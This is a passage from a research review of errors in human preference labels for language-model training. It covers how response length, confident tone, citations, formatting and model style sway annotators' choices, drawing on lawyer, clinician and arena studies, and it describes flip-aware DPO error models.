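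The last column of the table shows that the margin is worst at finding errors among close pairs, where they are most common. At a gap of 2, a right label should have a margin near +2 and a wrong one near −2, so even a rough estimate can tell them apart. At a gap of 0.1, the two margins are only 0.2 apart, and flagging labels by margin is hardly better than picking them at random.

A hard pair with the right label looks just like a mislabeled one. Oprea and Bâra discuss a case from HH-RLHF in which a user asks for pranks to play on a "nerd" at school. One reply recommends finding someone gullible and tricking them out of their wallet or phone. The other partly declines, then suggests filling the victim's locker with dog feces. The annotator chose the first. If a model scored the second higher, that disagreement wouldn't show whether the annotator had made a mistake or a reasonable choice between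 two bad answers. Oprea and Bâra attribute the modest scores on HH-RLHF to subtle comparisons and noisy annotation, but without rechecking the labels they can't say how much each contributes.

More judgments of the same pair would help distinguish a hard pair from an annotator's mistake. If 20 people compared the two pranks again and split 11 to 9, the pair would be hard, and neither label would be much of an error. If they split 19 to 1 against the recorded label, the original annotator probably made a mistake. The filter in HelpSteer3-Preference removes much of this information. After filtering, a pair on which annotators firmly disagreed can look like one they agreed on, or it may be missing from the dataset.

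## Does a difference in length predict error?

Which response is longer can predict label errors very well, but the direction of the prediction can reverse from one dataset to another. The clearest evidence comes from JudgmentBench, the collection of legal documents discussed earlier. JudgmentBench fixed the order of quality in advance, then reversed which document was longer in a second experiment.

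### Lawyers' choices between legal documents

Yang and colleagues took 30 tasks typical of large law firms, such as revising an indemnification clause or summarizing a credit agreement. For each task, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 50 documents at each of three levels: excellent, good and intermediate. The prompts differed only in the level they requested for six qualities, including precision, completeness and depth of analysis. Fifty-one lawyers, with a median of ten years' experience, then made 1,530 comparisons, with no option to declare a tie.

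The prompts for every quality level included an instruction to write concisely, but the better documents were still longer. In a typical task, the excellent document was 1.38 times as long as the good one and about twice as long as the intermediate one. The longer document was the better one in 99.3% of the comparisons, but the lawyers chose the better one in only 66.9%.

Some of these errors may be reasonable opinions about similar documents. When the researchers asked GPT-5.4 to compare neighboring levels, it preferred the higher one only 69 and 67 times out of 100. They had tried methods that produced clearer differences, but didn't want the comparisons to be trivial. The most senior lawyers, those with 20 or more years of experience, agreed least with the intended order. They chose the better document 55.7% of the time, compared with 74.3% for lawyers with four to seven years. The senior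 lawyers may have judged less carefully, or they may have valued brevity more than the intended order reflects. There were only seven of them, so a few people's tastes could account for much of the difference.

The researchers also divided the comparisons into four groups by the difference in word count:

| Difference in length | Comparisons | Lawyers chose the better document |
|---|---|---|
| 3–337 words | 383 | 64.0% |
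| 337–595 words | 383 | 67.1% |
| 596–961 words | 382 | 70.7% |
| 962–3,171 words | 382 | 65.7% |

The lawyers' success rate was only 65.7% in the bottom row of the table, where the gap in length was 962 words. Under the choice model, errors should become rarer as the gap grows, because a larger advantage in length should help the better document, and documents further apart in length also tend to be further apart in quality. If βΔq + γΔs grew in proportion to the gap, a 64% success rate at 170 words would imply about 96% at 962.

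Yang and colleagues found no statistically reliable trend (p = 0.206). They suggest that the lawyers may have responded more to which document was longer than to how much longer it was. A very long document may also make readers impatient and lose some of the advantage of its extra content. Each percentage in the table has a margin of error of about five points, so a slight upward trend could have gone undetected.

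The absolute difference in length is almost useless for finding errors here. A developer who rechecked only the pairs with the largest differences would find errors in 34% of them, compared with 33% of all pairs. This is a reason for caution about the error models that use this difference as an input, which are discussed two sections later.

The errors don't seem to cluster in particular tasks either. When two lawyers judged the same task and the same two quality levels, they agreed 55.3% of the time, although they usually saw different versions of the documents. If every lawyer had a 33.1% chance of error on every comparison, independently of the others, two lawyers would agree 55.7% of the time.

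Many of the lawyers must have skimmed the documents, because the median comparison took just under two minutes, which is enough to read about 500 words at an ordinary pace. But hasty reliance on length can't be the main explanation for their choices. Picking the longer document every time would have given them an almost perfect score, and they chose the better document in only 64.9% of the faster judgments and 70.8% of the slower ones.

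### Making the weaker document longer

The original pairs can't show how much length itself mattered, because length and quality almost always favored the same document. The researchers therefore reversed the difference in length:

1. They kept the excellent document from a pair that a lawyer had already judged.
2. They set a target length for a new version of the weaker document, so that it would be longer than the excellent one by as much as it had been shorter. If the excellent document had 2,000 words and the weaker one 1,200, the target was 2 × 2,000 − 1,200 = 2,800 words.
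3. The same model wrote the new version with the same settings and quality level, plus an instruction to reach a given word count without mentioning it.
4. The researchers accepted the first complete version that was within 5% of the target and longer than the excellent document. If a version missed, they adjusted the requested word count and tried again.
5. The lawyer compared the excellent document with the new version, in random order.

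The study stopped after 12 returning lawyers had made 300 judgments. They had chosen the excellent document in 211 of the 300 original pairs. After the pairs were changed so that the weaker document was longer, they chose the excellent document only 131 times.

| Comparison | Judgments | Chose excellent when it was longer | Chose excellent when it was shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent vs. intermediate | 180 | 74.4% | 42.8% |
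| Excellent vs. good | 120 | 64.2% | 45.0% |
| All | 300 | 70.3% | 43.7% |

Measured against the intended order of quality, the error rate rose from about 30% to 56%. The 95% confidence interval for the increase is 11.3 to 41.1 percentage points, so the increase is unlikely to be due to chance, but its size is uncertain. In the choice model, difficulty alone can't raise the error rate above 50%. But 56% is close to 50%, and there were only 12 lawyers, so the result doesn't establish that most lawyers would get such pairs wrong.

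In the original judgments in this table, the lawyers erred on 26% of the pairs two quality levels apart and 36% of the pairs one level apart, which fits the prediction that errors are rarer when the quality gap is larger. However, the pairs two levels apart also differed more in length, and once length favored the weaker document, the error rates were 57% and 55%, respectively.

### How much of the preference depends on length?

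Yang and colleagues use a simple model to divide the lawyers' preference for excellent documents into two parts:

p_before = 0.5 + Q + L

p_after = 0.5 + Q − L

L is the part that reverses when the length difference reverses. Q is whatever else favors the excellent document. The model assumes that being longer helps the excellent document exactly as much as being shorter hurts it, and that Q stays the same.

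Subtracting the second equation from the first leaves 2L, so L is half the drop, or (70.3 − 43.7) / 2 = 13.3 percentage points. Q is the average of the two rates minus 50, or 7.0 points. L and Q add up to the original 20.3-point advantage over chance, about 66% of which is associated with length.

The confidence intervals are wide, at 5.7 to 20.5 points for L and 0.7 to 13.2 points for Q. The share left for everything except length could be anywhere from 6% to 57%. These intervals account for differences between lawyers but not for similarities between judgments of the same task, so the real uncertainty is probably greater.

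Fitting the earlier choice model to the same two rates gives a βΔq of 0.30 and a γΔs of 0.56 in either direction, so length counted for almost twice as much as everything else. In both models, lawyers comparing documents of equal length would choose the excellent one about 57% of the time. Q is larger for pairs two levels apart than for those one level apart (8.6 points against 4.6), as expected if it mostly reflects quality, but the researchers give no separate intervals for these figures.

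The researchers do not call L the lawyers' length bias, because a longer legal document may contain more useful analysis. Good legal work often means covering exceptions and details, and completeness was one of the six qualities the researchers used to define the levels. The new versions may also differ from the old ones in more than length. For example, a model that has to add several hundred words to an intermediate memo might include an exception that the excellent memo missed. A lawyer would then have a good reason to prefer the longer memo, and the intended order would be wrong about that pair.

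Even a small improvement in the rewritten documents would change the estimates. If better content accounted for 5 points of the drop, L would be 10.8 points instead of 13.3, and the excellent document's original advantage from everything except length would be 9.5 instead of 7.0. Lawyers could check whether the content improved by assessing the rewritten documents separately for substance.

### What if a developer always favored the longer text?

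After seeing the original pairs, a developer might decide to relabel every pair in favor of the longer document. Measured against the intended order of quality, the results would be:

| | Lawyers' labels that are right | Right after relabeling to the longer text |
|---|---|---|
| 1,530 original pairs | 66.9% | 99.3% |
| 300 pairs with the weaker text longer | 43.7% | 0% |

The rule would correct almost every error in the original dataset. It would get every label in the second set wrong, including the 131 that the lawyers got right, because the researchers accepted only new versions longer than the excellent document.

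A rule that always prefers the longer document is right only in the pairs where that document is better. If lawyers are right 70.3% of the time in those pairs and 43.7% in the rest, replacing their labels with the rule's improves accuracy only when the longer document is better in more than about 60% of pairs. Below about 44%, always preferring the shorter document would improve accuracy instead. Between those figures, the developer should keep the lawyers' labels, which are more accurate than either rule's. At 50%, for example, the lawyers are right 57% of the time and each rule is right 50% of the time.

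A developer can't tell from the votes alone which of these situations applies. In the original versions of the 300 pairs, the longer document was nearly always better, and the lawyers favored it in about 70% of pairs. In the rewritten versions, the longer document was always worse by the intended order, but the lawyers still favored it in 56% of pairs. A developer who saw only that most labels favored the longer text could easily apply the wrong rule. Checking a sample of pairs against the reference standard would show how often the longer text was better.

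An AI judge may not be a good substitute for that check, because it could favor longer responses and so approve the labels that a developer wanted it to question. Claude Opus 4.8 chose the document intended to be better in 89.0% of the original comparisons, but always choosing the longer document would have scored 99.3%. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of AI judges and medical answers, found that each doubling of an answer's length went with a rise of about 1.3 places in the judges' rankings on one set of questions. The study compared answers to the same question and controlled for which model wrote each answer and where it appeared.

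### Length in other human judgments

Much of the early concern about length came from work on reward models. *A Long Way to Go*, by Singhal and colleagues (2023), examined three preference datasets and found that reward scores rose strongly with length. Annotators supplied the labels in only one of them, WebGPT, which contains about 19,600 comparisons of long answers to questions. The labels in the second came from upvotes on the technical forum Stack Exchange, and a program produced the third dataset by prompting a model for better and worse responses. The result showed that reward models could learn a preference for length from very different sources, but it did not show that the labels were wrong.

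*Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models* (2023) found that GPT-4 usually preferred the longer of two answers, but recognized the same problem. Without a ground truth for each comparison, it could not rule out that the longer answers were better. Later work on AI judges, summarized in *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026), attributes most of the advantage of longer answers to the additional information in them.

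Human judgments collected since then vary considerably. Oprea and Bâra found only a modest effect of length in HH-RLHF. The chosen texts were on average 2.87 words, or 16 characters, longer, and in most pairs the difference was close to zero. When they gave a reward model length as an extra input, its AUC rose from 0.74 to 0.77. (AUC measures how well a model separates two groups, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.) Adding a toxicity score instead raised it to 0.80. Both gains are in predicting which response annotators chose, not whether they chose wrongly.

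The effect was much stronger in PRISM, the public dataset that Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analyzed in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*. In PRISM, 1,396 people talked to language models and rated their responses out of 100. Up to four models answered each opening prompt, which let Chen, Zheng and Zhu compare responses that the same person had rated for the same prompt. Of the 12 features they measured, length had the strongest association with the ratings. A response one standard deviation longer received 5.56 more points, after adjusting for the other features, the model that wrote it and its position on the screen. Relevance to the prompt came next, at 3.69 points.

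Even so, length explains only a small part of what people liked. Their highest and lowest ratings for the same prompt typically differed by 52 points. Later in the conversations, when people rated two responses from the same model, the association with length fell to 1.84 points. One plausible reason is that the opening comparisons included cases where one response addressed the question and another was dismissive. People would then have preferred the longer response partly for its substance, and two responses from the same model probably differ less in substance.

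Chen and colleagues found that people perceived longer responses as more factual and informative, but they can't count errors because nobody checked the responses against a reference standard. Elhassan and colleagues similarly found that clinicians tended to prefer longer answers. The next section compares that preference with the clinicians' accuracy ratings.

### Why the effect varies between datasets

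Part of the variation comes from how much the responses in a dataset differ in length. Suppose every group of annotators had the same preference for length, with γΔs rising by 0.3 for each extra 100 words. They would choose the longer of two equally good responses 50.7% of the time if the responses differed by 10 words, and 71% of the time if they differed by 300 words. The small average difference in HH-RLHF therefore doesn't show that its annotators cared less about length than the people in PRISM.

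The pattern also depends on the range of lengths. In *PARIKSHA* (2024), a study of responses in several languages, people slightly favored longer responses. This preference grew with the difference in length up to 100 words, then weakened. The flat pattern among the lawyers doesn't necessarily contradict this, because PARIKSHA limited responses to 300 words. All of its differences would fit in the top row of the lawyers' table, so the two studies cover mostly separate ranges. PARIKSHA suggests that its longest responses may have contained gibberish, which would be a good reason to favor them less.

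Longer responses also contain different things in different datasets. *Dataset Featurization* (2025) used a language model to find features that predict human preferences. "Is longer and more detailed" was among the strongest for SHP, a dataset based on Reddit votes. For HH-RLHF, the strongest positive features were educational content and a clear structure. An annotator who favors educational content will often choose a longer response without caring about length, but in a model with length as its only input, that choice would look like a preference for length.

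Chen and colleagues found that length influenced preferences more when the prompt was long or the conversation was about a controversial topic. People also differed consistently in how much they favored longer responses. If these differences follow a normal distribution, the estimates imply that roughly one person in eleven prefers shorter responses, other things being equal.

Some of these differences are clearly matters of taste. People who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave length less weight in later ones, while those who had asked for more detail gave it more. *compar:IA* describes many such effects as tendencies in human judgment, not annotation errors. The right choice may depend on whether someone wants brevity or detail, but a developer would struggle to tell these people apart from their ratings alone. When Chen and colleagues split each person's conversations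 in half and estimated each feature's weight separately in each half, the two sets of estimates had an average correlation of only 0.02.

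## Do confident tone, citations and formatting predict error?

A confident tone or a citation gives readers a reason to believe an answer, whereas greater length often helps an answer win by adding content. Features such as tone and citations are called factual markers because they suggest accuracy, but a false statement can have them as easily as a true one. If annotators rely on these markers when they don't check the facts, labels that favor the more confident or better-referenced response should be wrong more often than other labels.

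A proper test would vary the feature, establish which response was better, and record which one people chose. The lawyers' study did all three for length. Each study below omits at least one of these steps, so the evidence that confident tone, citations and formatting cause wrong labels is less direct.

### Confident tone

Hosking and colleagues knew of no earlier work on how tone affects people's judgments of language models. They had five models summarize news articles, write product descriptions and answer how-to questions. For some responses, they gave the model a hidden instruction to sound cautious and uncertain, to sound authoritative and persuasive, to use simple words as if for a child, or to use technical language. For others, they gave no such instruction.

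One group of crowdworkers scored the responses, 1,500 in all, for overall quality. A second group marked errors, with directions to look up facts on Wikipedia or Google. A third rated how assertive and complex each response was, which confirmed that the hidden instructions had worked. The researchers then checked a sample for errors themselves. These are the shares of responses in which each side found an error, leaving out refusals:

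| Hidden instruction | Factual errors, crowdworkers | Factual errors, researchers | Request misrepresented, crowdworkers | Request misrepresented, researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 8.5% | 14.6% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% | 5.0% | 15.2% |
| Sound assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 2.6% | 19.3% |
| Use simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% | 4.1% | 16.7% |
| Use technical language | 4.4% | 18.6% | 2.4% | 10.2% |

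The crowdworkers caught about 57% of the factual errors in cautious responses, 21% in ordinary ones and 9% in assertive ones, assuming that every factual error they marked was real and that the researchers' sample was typical.

In the first three rows, crowdworkers thought the assertive responses were the most accurate and the cautious ones the least, while the researchers found the opposite order. This is worse than missing errors, because someone who chose whichever response seemed more accurate would tend to choose the less accurate style.

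The researchers' error rates in the table are imprecise, though, because they checked only 300 responses across five styles, or about 60 per style. The gap between 24.6% and 12.5% amounts to roughly eight responses, which could be due to chance. But even if all three styles contained errors equally often, the crowdworkers would still have seen about three times as many errors in the cautious responses as in the assertive ones.

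The hidden instructions changed the content of responses as well as their tone. Asked how to make sloe gin, one model given the cautious instruction said it didn't know much about sloe gin and explained how to make regular gin instead. A reader has good reason to mark that answer down whatever its tone. People also tended to see complex responses as assertive and simple ones as unassertive, so complexity and assertiveness are hard to separate.

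Technical language did not have the same effect on factual judgments. Crowdworkers reported nearly the same rate of factual errors in simple and technical responses, and the researchers found fewer in the technical ones. But technical language may have hidden repetition, which the researchers found in 15.2% of the technical responses and crowdworkers in only 3.2%. For responses written with no style instruction, the rates were 5.1% and 3.2%.

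The crowdworkers scored each response instead of choosing between two, so none of this produced preference labels. Their overall scores correlated with assertiveness at 0.68, and the cautious responses scored lowest. Those low scores were partly deserved, because the cautious instruction raised the refusal rate from 3.5% to 24%. In the researchers' earlier experiment on 900 responses, refusals lowered the overall score more than any other kind of error, and factual errors lowered it much less. So an annotator could notice a mistake in a confident answer and still prefer it. That label would be wrong if judged by accuracy, even though the annotator wasn't misled.

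The natural signed feature for an error detector is the chosen response's assertiveness minus the rejected response's. Hosking and colleagues give good reason to expect that labels with a high value on this feature are wrong more often when accuracy is the reference standard. We can't work out how much more often, because the error ratings and overall scores came from different people.

### Citations that people don't check

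Citations are easier to measure than confidence because they can be counted. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) collected 12,652 votes from visitors to Chatbot Arena on answers from language models that search the web and cite sources. The researchers added differences in style between the answers to a Bradley-Terry model, as other arenas do.

Answers with more citations tended to win. The coefficient was 0.209, so a one-unit advantage on the researchers' normalized scale would turn an even choice into about 55 to 45. The coefficient for length was 0.334. The association with citations was strongest when people wanted an analysis. It was not statistically reliable when they wanted guidance, such as help with debugging, perhaps because people who can test the advice have less need for a source.

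Miroyan and colleagues also tested whether the citations supported the text. They retrieved the web pages cited in about 800 conversations and had a language model split each answer into claims and compare each claim with the page cited for it. The coefficient was 0.29 for supporting citations and 0.27 for irrelevant ones, so on this evidence voters rewarded the two almost equally. Citations that contradicted the claim had no reliable effect.

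This is the best-known evidence that citations mislead people, but it falls short of showing that the votes were wrong. A claim can be true even if the page cited for it is about something else. The irrelevant group included pages that were only loosely related and claims that went slightly beyond what the page said. An answer that makes more claims also has room for more citations of every kind, so the coefficient for irrelevant ones may partly reflect how much ground the answer covers. Miroyan and colleagues describe their analysis as purely correlational, and they treat a vote as a record of what one user wanted, not as a verdict on which answer was correct. (Three experts who reviewed 100 conversations agreed with the user 68% of the time, leaving out ties.)

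Their results suggest that voters considered which sources an answer cited as well as how many. After the researchers adjusted for the number of citations, answers that cited Wikipedia did slightly worse, and those that cited technical sites, blogs or social media did slightly better. In one case, a user asking about sports news sensibly chose an answer that had more recent information and cited a news outlet's sports section over one that cited Wikipedia, so the type of source was a fair clue to the better answer.

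An experiment can separate the effect of citations on trust from the effect of the answer itself. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 people each asked ChatGPT ten questions and rated how much they trusted the replies, from 1 to 10. The researchers cut the replies to three sentences and randomly assigned people to see no citations, one or five. Of those shown citations, some saw links that a web search had found for the reply. Others saw links taken at random from other participants' questions, so a reply about the moon might have cited a page about cooking.

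Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five, and the difference between one and five was too small to be reliable. After adjustment for people's backgrounds, valid citations raised trust by 0.39 points. Trust was 0.27 points lower with random citations than with valid ones, which leaves a gain of only about 0.13 over no citations. Ding and colleagues say that citations increased trust even when they were random, but they don't directly test random citations against none. With groups of this size, the standard error of that difference would be at least 0.1, so the true gain could easily be zero.

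People could see where a citation led just by moving the mouse over it, but they did this for only 193 of 1,976 replies, or slightly under 10%. When they did look at a random citation, they trusted the reply no more than the other group trusted replies without citations.

Random citations did much worse than valid ones in this experiment, whereas in Search Arena irrelevant citations did about as well as supporting ones. One likely reason is that a search-based model's irrelevant citations look relevant. Its sources are usually on the right subject, so a reader has to open the page to discover that it doesn't support the claim. A reader can see at once that a link taken from another question is irrelevant. If so, the number of citations would be a poor feature for finding wrong labels, and a developer would do better to count the citations that fail when someone checks them. Checking takes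 much more work than counting, but a program can easily detect broken web addresses like the ones that attracted Anthropic's crowdworkers.

### Invented references and rich formatting

Ding and colleagues measured trust, but people might trust an answer slightly more without choosing it over another. In *Humans or LLMs as the Judge?* (2024), Guiming Hardy Chen and colleagues measured something closer to preference labels. They added material such as invented references or richer formatting to one of two answers and checked how often this changed which answer people or AI judges preferred. The additions swayed both kinds of judge, to different degrees.

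This method gives better evidence of cause than counting votes, because it adds references or formatting without changing the substance of the answer. Someone who switches to an answer after it gains a made-up reference has responded to the reference. But the new label is certain to be wrong only if the other answer was better. If the two answers were equally good, the new choice is no worse than the old one, except that it rewards a fabrication.

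Added material also makes an answer longer, so *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026), which tests AI judges for the same two biases, limits differences in length.

Most of the other evidence on formatting comes from arenas, such as the French one where responses with bold text were more likely to win. Miroyan and colleagues compared one model with and without web search in 544 votes on general questions. For requests to edit or process text, people leaned toward the version without search, which used lists and headings more often (74% of its answers against 56%). Neither the preference nor the difference in formatting was statistically reliable.

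Formatting is also part of what people ask for. A user who requests a numbered list and gets a paragraph has a worse answer, and Hosking and colleagues counted this as an error in its own right. Headings can also make a long answer easier to use. So a preference for the tidier response is weak evidence that the label is wrong, unless the reference standard covers only accuracy.

### Why fluency no longer separates responses

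Fluency used to be an obvious candidate for a feature that misleads annotators. A false response can look better than a true one if it is better written, and broken grammar is easier to notice than a wrong date.

However, a feature can only affect the choice when the two responses differ in it, and language models now rarely make mistakes in English. In the first experiment by Hosking and colleagues, crowdworkers found grammar or spelling errors in 0.8% to 1.4% of responses, depending on the model. If such errors occur independently in 1.4% of responses, only 2.8% of pairs contain exactly one response with an error. Even if annotators always chose the error-free response in those pairs, someone who predicted their choices from fluency alone, and guessed on all other pairs, would be right 51.4% of the time. If 20% of responses had such errors, 32% of pairs would differ, and the same person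 would be right 66% of the time.

Hosking and colleagues used ten kinds of error to predict overall quality scores, and fluency got zero weight. They dropped it from their experiment on tone because fluency errors were so rare. They still expect fluency to matter to people in general. The dataset had hardly any ungrammatical responses, so the zero weight doesn't mean that annotators would ignore bad grammar.

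Those figures are for English responses from 2023 models. In languages that models write poorly, responses may still differ in fluency, as the suspected gibberish in PARIKSHA suggests. By most reference standards, a difference in grammar would then be a real difference in quality, so it would not necessarily predict wrong labels.

### Clinicians who chose and rated the same answers

Elhassan and colleagues had clinicians choose between medical answers and also rate them for safety, whereas the arenas have no such ratings. The full collection has 26,804 choices between answers from 13 language models, made by more than 736 clinicians in over 28 countries. Clinicians rated each answer from −2 to +2 on several criteria, with negative ratings for content that could mislead or harm.

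The researchers could compare choices with ratings in 5,168 pairs, about a fifth of the total. Two of the criteria were available for fewer pairs.

| Criterion | Pairs | Chosen answer rated lower | Same rating | Chosen answer rated higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 5,162 | 4.0% | 42.0% | 54.0% |
| Accuracy | 5,164 | 2.1% | 36.9% | 61.0% |
| Handling of uncertainty | 3,807 | 4.0% | 41.3% | 54.7% |
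| Clinical reasoning | 3,812 | 2.4% | 39.1% | 58.5% |

Elhassan and colleagues emphasize the first two percentages in each row combined. In 46.0% of pairs, the chosen answer was no safer than the rejected one, and in 19.8% it had no advantage on any of the available criteria. They conclude that preference is a poor proxy for clinical safety.

But nearly all of that 46.0% consists of ties, and a clinician choosing between two equally harmless answers has to decide on other grounds. A tie may also mean that both answers were dangerous. The label is then still a fair comparison, but neither answer is safe to learn from. If harmlessness is the reference standard, the label is wrong in 4.0% of all pairs, or 6.9% of pairs where the two ratings differ.

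Such rates may be too low because the same clinician made the choice and gave the ratings. Hosking and colleagues found signs that an overall impression spills over into specific ratings. When they showed crowdworkers a response written for a different prompt, the workers rightly called it irrelevant, but they also marked it as having more factual errors and self-contradictions, though the mismatch couldn't have caused either. A second clinician who rated the answers without choosing between them would be a better reference standard.

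Elhassan and colleagues also convert the feature groups' scores for predicting the choices, described earlier, into percentage shares. Length, clarity and completeness, which they call surface features, account for 51.6%, the ratings for accuracy and harmlessness for 48.3%, and cautious behavior, meaning refusals and referrals to further care, for 0.1%. Surface features also had the largest share in each of the six specialties or groupings that the researchers list separately, with the widest margin in urology (66% to 34%).

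The label "surface" isn't fully accurate, because a rating for completeness captures part of the substance. A medical answer that leaves out a warning sign is unsafe as well as incomplete. The researchers report one score for the whole group, so it's unclear how much length contributed without the two ratings. As with fluency, refusals and referrals were too rare to predict many choices, so the 0.1% for cautious behavior doesn't mean that clinicians were indifferent to caution. Each appeared in fewer than 8% of answers in every breakdown by length.

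Clinicians preferred longer answers. The paper reports that long responses failed on accuracy 49.6% of the time and short ones 24.1%, but this doesn't show that clinicians chose the worse answers, because the comparison mixes different questions. Hard cases probably draw long answers, and answers to longer case descriptions also failed more often. Between two answers to the same question, clinicians rarely chose the one they rated as less accurate, so if length misled them, it must have affected their accuracy ratings too.

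The failure rates by length also don't fit the failure rates by model. The harmlessness failure rate is 49.7% for long responses and 22.6% for short ones, but none of the twelve models listed individually fails more than 18.0% of the time. An average can't be higher than every number that goes into it, so the rates by length and by model must cover different ratings.

The comparison between models has a similar problem. The paper's chart of preference against harmlessness failures shows a correlation of −0.61, but recalculating it from the paper's table of twelve models gives about −0.06, practically no relationship. If the correlation is between failures and how strongly clinicians preferred each model, −0.61 would mean that the preferred models were safer, contrary to the paper's conclusion. A value near zero fits that conclusion better, but twelve models are too few to establish it.

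The models didn't answer the same questions either. GPT-4o failed on accuracy in 35.4% of ratings and two Llama models in none, but GPT-4o had to interpret electrocardiogram images and the Llama models did not. Elhassan and colleagues say themselves that these figures are not a direct comparison of the models and that their analysis does not identify causes. The ratings of individual pairs are better evidence about labels, since both answers address the same case. (The researchers also reverse the labels that their ratings contradict, a step that a later section discusses.)

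### When style gives away the author

Tone, citations, formatting and length tend to vary together because each language model has its own habits. A developer who finds that one of these features predicts labels may have found only that annotators like a particular model's answers. *Style over Substance* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) shows how large this problem can be in EmoPrefer, a dataset in which people watched a video clip and picked the more accurate of two descriptions of the emotions in it.

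Seven systems wrote the descriptions in the larger part of the dataset, and each pair came from two different systems. The researchers excluded pairs that the annotator had called equal, which left 1,625. They then tried to predict the choices without using the video or the text, and scored the predictions by weighted F1, on which guessing gets about 50 and perfect prediction 100.

| What the predictor used | All 1,625 pairs | 310 pairs of similar length |
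|---|---|---|
| Length of the descriptions | 56.1 | 40.0 |
| Which systems wrote them | 65.5 | 63.6 |
| Both | 65.8 | 64.4 |
| The text, with a trained language model | 66.5 | 65.6 |
| The text, video frames and sound, with a trained model | 66.8 | 65.3 |

Knowing which system wrote each description was much more useful than knowing the description's length, and nearly as good as a trained model that had the video, the sound and the full text. Shuffling the systems' names reduced the score to 47.3, so the predictor depended on those names.

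Removing names from the dataset wouldn't hide which system wrote each description, because a simple classifier that counted words could identify which of the seven systems it was 99.5% of the time. The systems' win rates ranged from 32% to 79%, and the wordiest system won 63% of its comparisons, so length alone didn't explain which systems people favored.

The pattern also persists when several annotators agree. In the smaller, earlier part of EmoPrefer, three people had agreed on every label, but there were only two systems, whose responses almost always differed in length. Length alone and the system's name alone each scored 79.7. The annotators may have shared a taste for one system's style, or that system may have described the videos better. It is very hard to tell which, because only one pair had responses of similar length.

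This uncertainty limits what the audit can show about wrong labels. The audit compares predictions with annotators' choices, and Yang and colleagues caution that their results don't mean people's preferences are only about style. A system with a high win rate may win because it is better at reading emotions. The researchers recommend balancing how often each system wins when compared with another, and having several people judge each pair, which was not done for the larger part of the dataset.

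In 552 of the 1,625 pairs, the annotator chose the description from the system with the lower win rate. An error detector trained to predict the usual choice would flag those labels. Some may be slips, but others may come from annotators who watched closely and noticed that the usually better system had described the video incorrectly. The trained models chose the system with the higher win rate on most of these pairs, so their disagreement with the label would be weak evidence of a mistake. Someone would have to watch the videos again to find out which labels were wrong.

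## Can an error model be learned from the labels alone?

Checking every suspicious label by hand is expensive, so several research groups have tried to identify wrong labels from the labels and texts alone. Their methods estimate both how likely people are to prefer each response and how likely a recorded label is to reverse that preference. These methods can identify errors that researchers deliberately put into a dataset. Errors in ordinary human labels are harder to identify because different combinations of preference and error can fit the same labels equally well.

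### A flip probability for every pair

FA-DPO (flipping-aware direct preference optimization) is the error model from *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu et al., AAAI 2026), mentioned earlier for its length features. It describes labeling as two steps. The annotator first forms a preference, which favors a given response with probability p under the Bradley-Terry model. Then something external, such as a distraction or deliberate tampering, reverses the label with probability ε.

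A recorded label can therefore arise in two ways. Either the annotator preferred that response and nothing went wrong, or the annotator preferred the other one and the label flipped:

P(recorded label) = (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p)

With p = 0.7 and ε = 0.2, this probability is 0.56 + 0.06 = 0.62. The training loss is its negative logarithm, which equals the ordinary DPO loss when ε = 0.

This definition of a flip covers slips but leaves out systematic mistakes. Someone who carefully chooses the friendly answer with the wrong boiling point has recorded the choice they intended, so their mistake is part of p, and even a perfect estimate of ε would not show that the label is wrong.

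Xu and colleagues estimate ε with a logistic regression on six features of the pair:

- **Length:** the average length of the two responses and the absolute difference between them.
- **Log-likelihood:** the average log-probability that the language model gives the two responses, and the absolute difference. Xu and colleagues expect people to find improbable text harder to understand.
- **Implicit reward:** the average and absolute difference of the scores that DPO uses in place of a reward model's.

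The regression multiplies each feature by a learned weight, adds the results to a constant, and converts the sum into a probability with the logistic function.

There is little evidence that the length features help predict labeling errors. Xu and colleagues suggest that long responses may raise the error rate because they are more work to read, citing *Humans or LLMs as the Judge?*. But the experiments from that study described in the previous section tested whether adding references or formatting to an answer sways a judge, not whether long responses cause mistakes. Among the lawyers in JudgmentBench, the absolute difference in length was almost useless for finding errors. The log-likelihood features also partly duplicate the length features, because they use the log-probability of the whole response, which falls as the response gets longer.

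All six features are unsigned, so if annotators favor longer responses, the method can only treat that as part of their true preference.

Training alternates between the two models:

1. Train the language model on the recorded labels with the ordinary DPO loss for a while, a stage called warmup.
2. Hold the language model fixed and adjust the regression weights for a number of batches.
3. Hold the regression weights fixed and train the language model with the new loss for a number of batches.
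4. Repeat steps 2 and 3.

Warmup relies on the common observation that neural networks learn general patterns before they memorize individual wrong labels. It is also necessary because, before training, the language model is identical to its frozen reference copy, so every implicit reward is zero and p is 0.5 for every pair. The formula then gives 0.5 whatever ε is, so the labels carry no information about flips.

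### How the flip probability changes training

Training on a label pushes the model toward the recorded choice. In ordinary DPO, the strength of the push is 1 − p, where p is now the probability that the model in training gives to that choice. FA-DPO multiplies this by another factor:

weight = (1 − p) × (1 − 2ε)p / ((1 − 2ε)p + ε)

For a label to which the model gives a 70% chance, the weights are:

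| Flip probability ε | Weight | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | Same as DPO |
| 0.2 | 0.20 | Weaker push toward the recorded choice |
| 0.5 | 0 | No push |
| 0.8 | −0.33 | Push toward the other response |

The value in the last row is larger than the one in the first because a label with an 80% chance of being reversed is equivalent to the opposite label with a 20% chance of being reversed. The model assigns that opposite choice a probability of only 30%, so the correction is larger.

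Two older methods use a single flip rate for the whole dataset, which the developer must choose in advance. Mitchell's cDPO trains on a mixture of the recorded label, with weight 1 − ε, and its reverse, with weight ε. In rDPO, by Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, the reversed label counts negatively. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the rDPO loss as

((1 − ε) × loss on the recorded label − ε × loss on the reversed label) / (1 − 2ε)

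With ε set to 0.2 everywhere, the methods weight labels as follows:

| Model's probability for the recorded choice | DPO | cDPO | rDPO | FA-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.70 | 1.23 | 0.21 |
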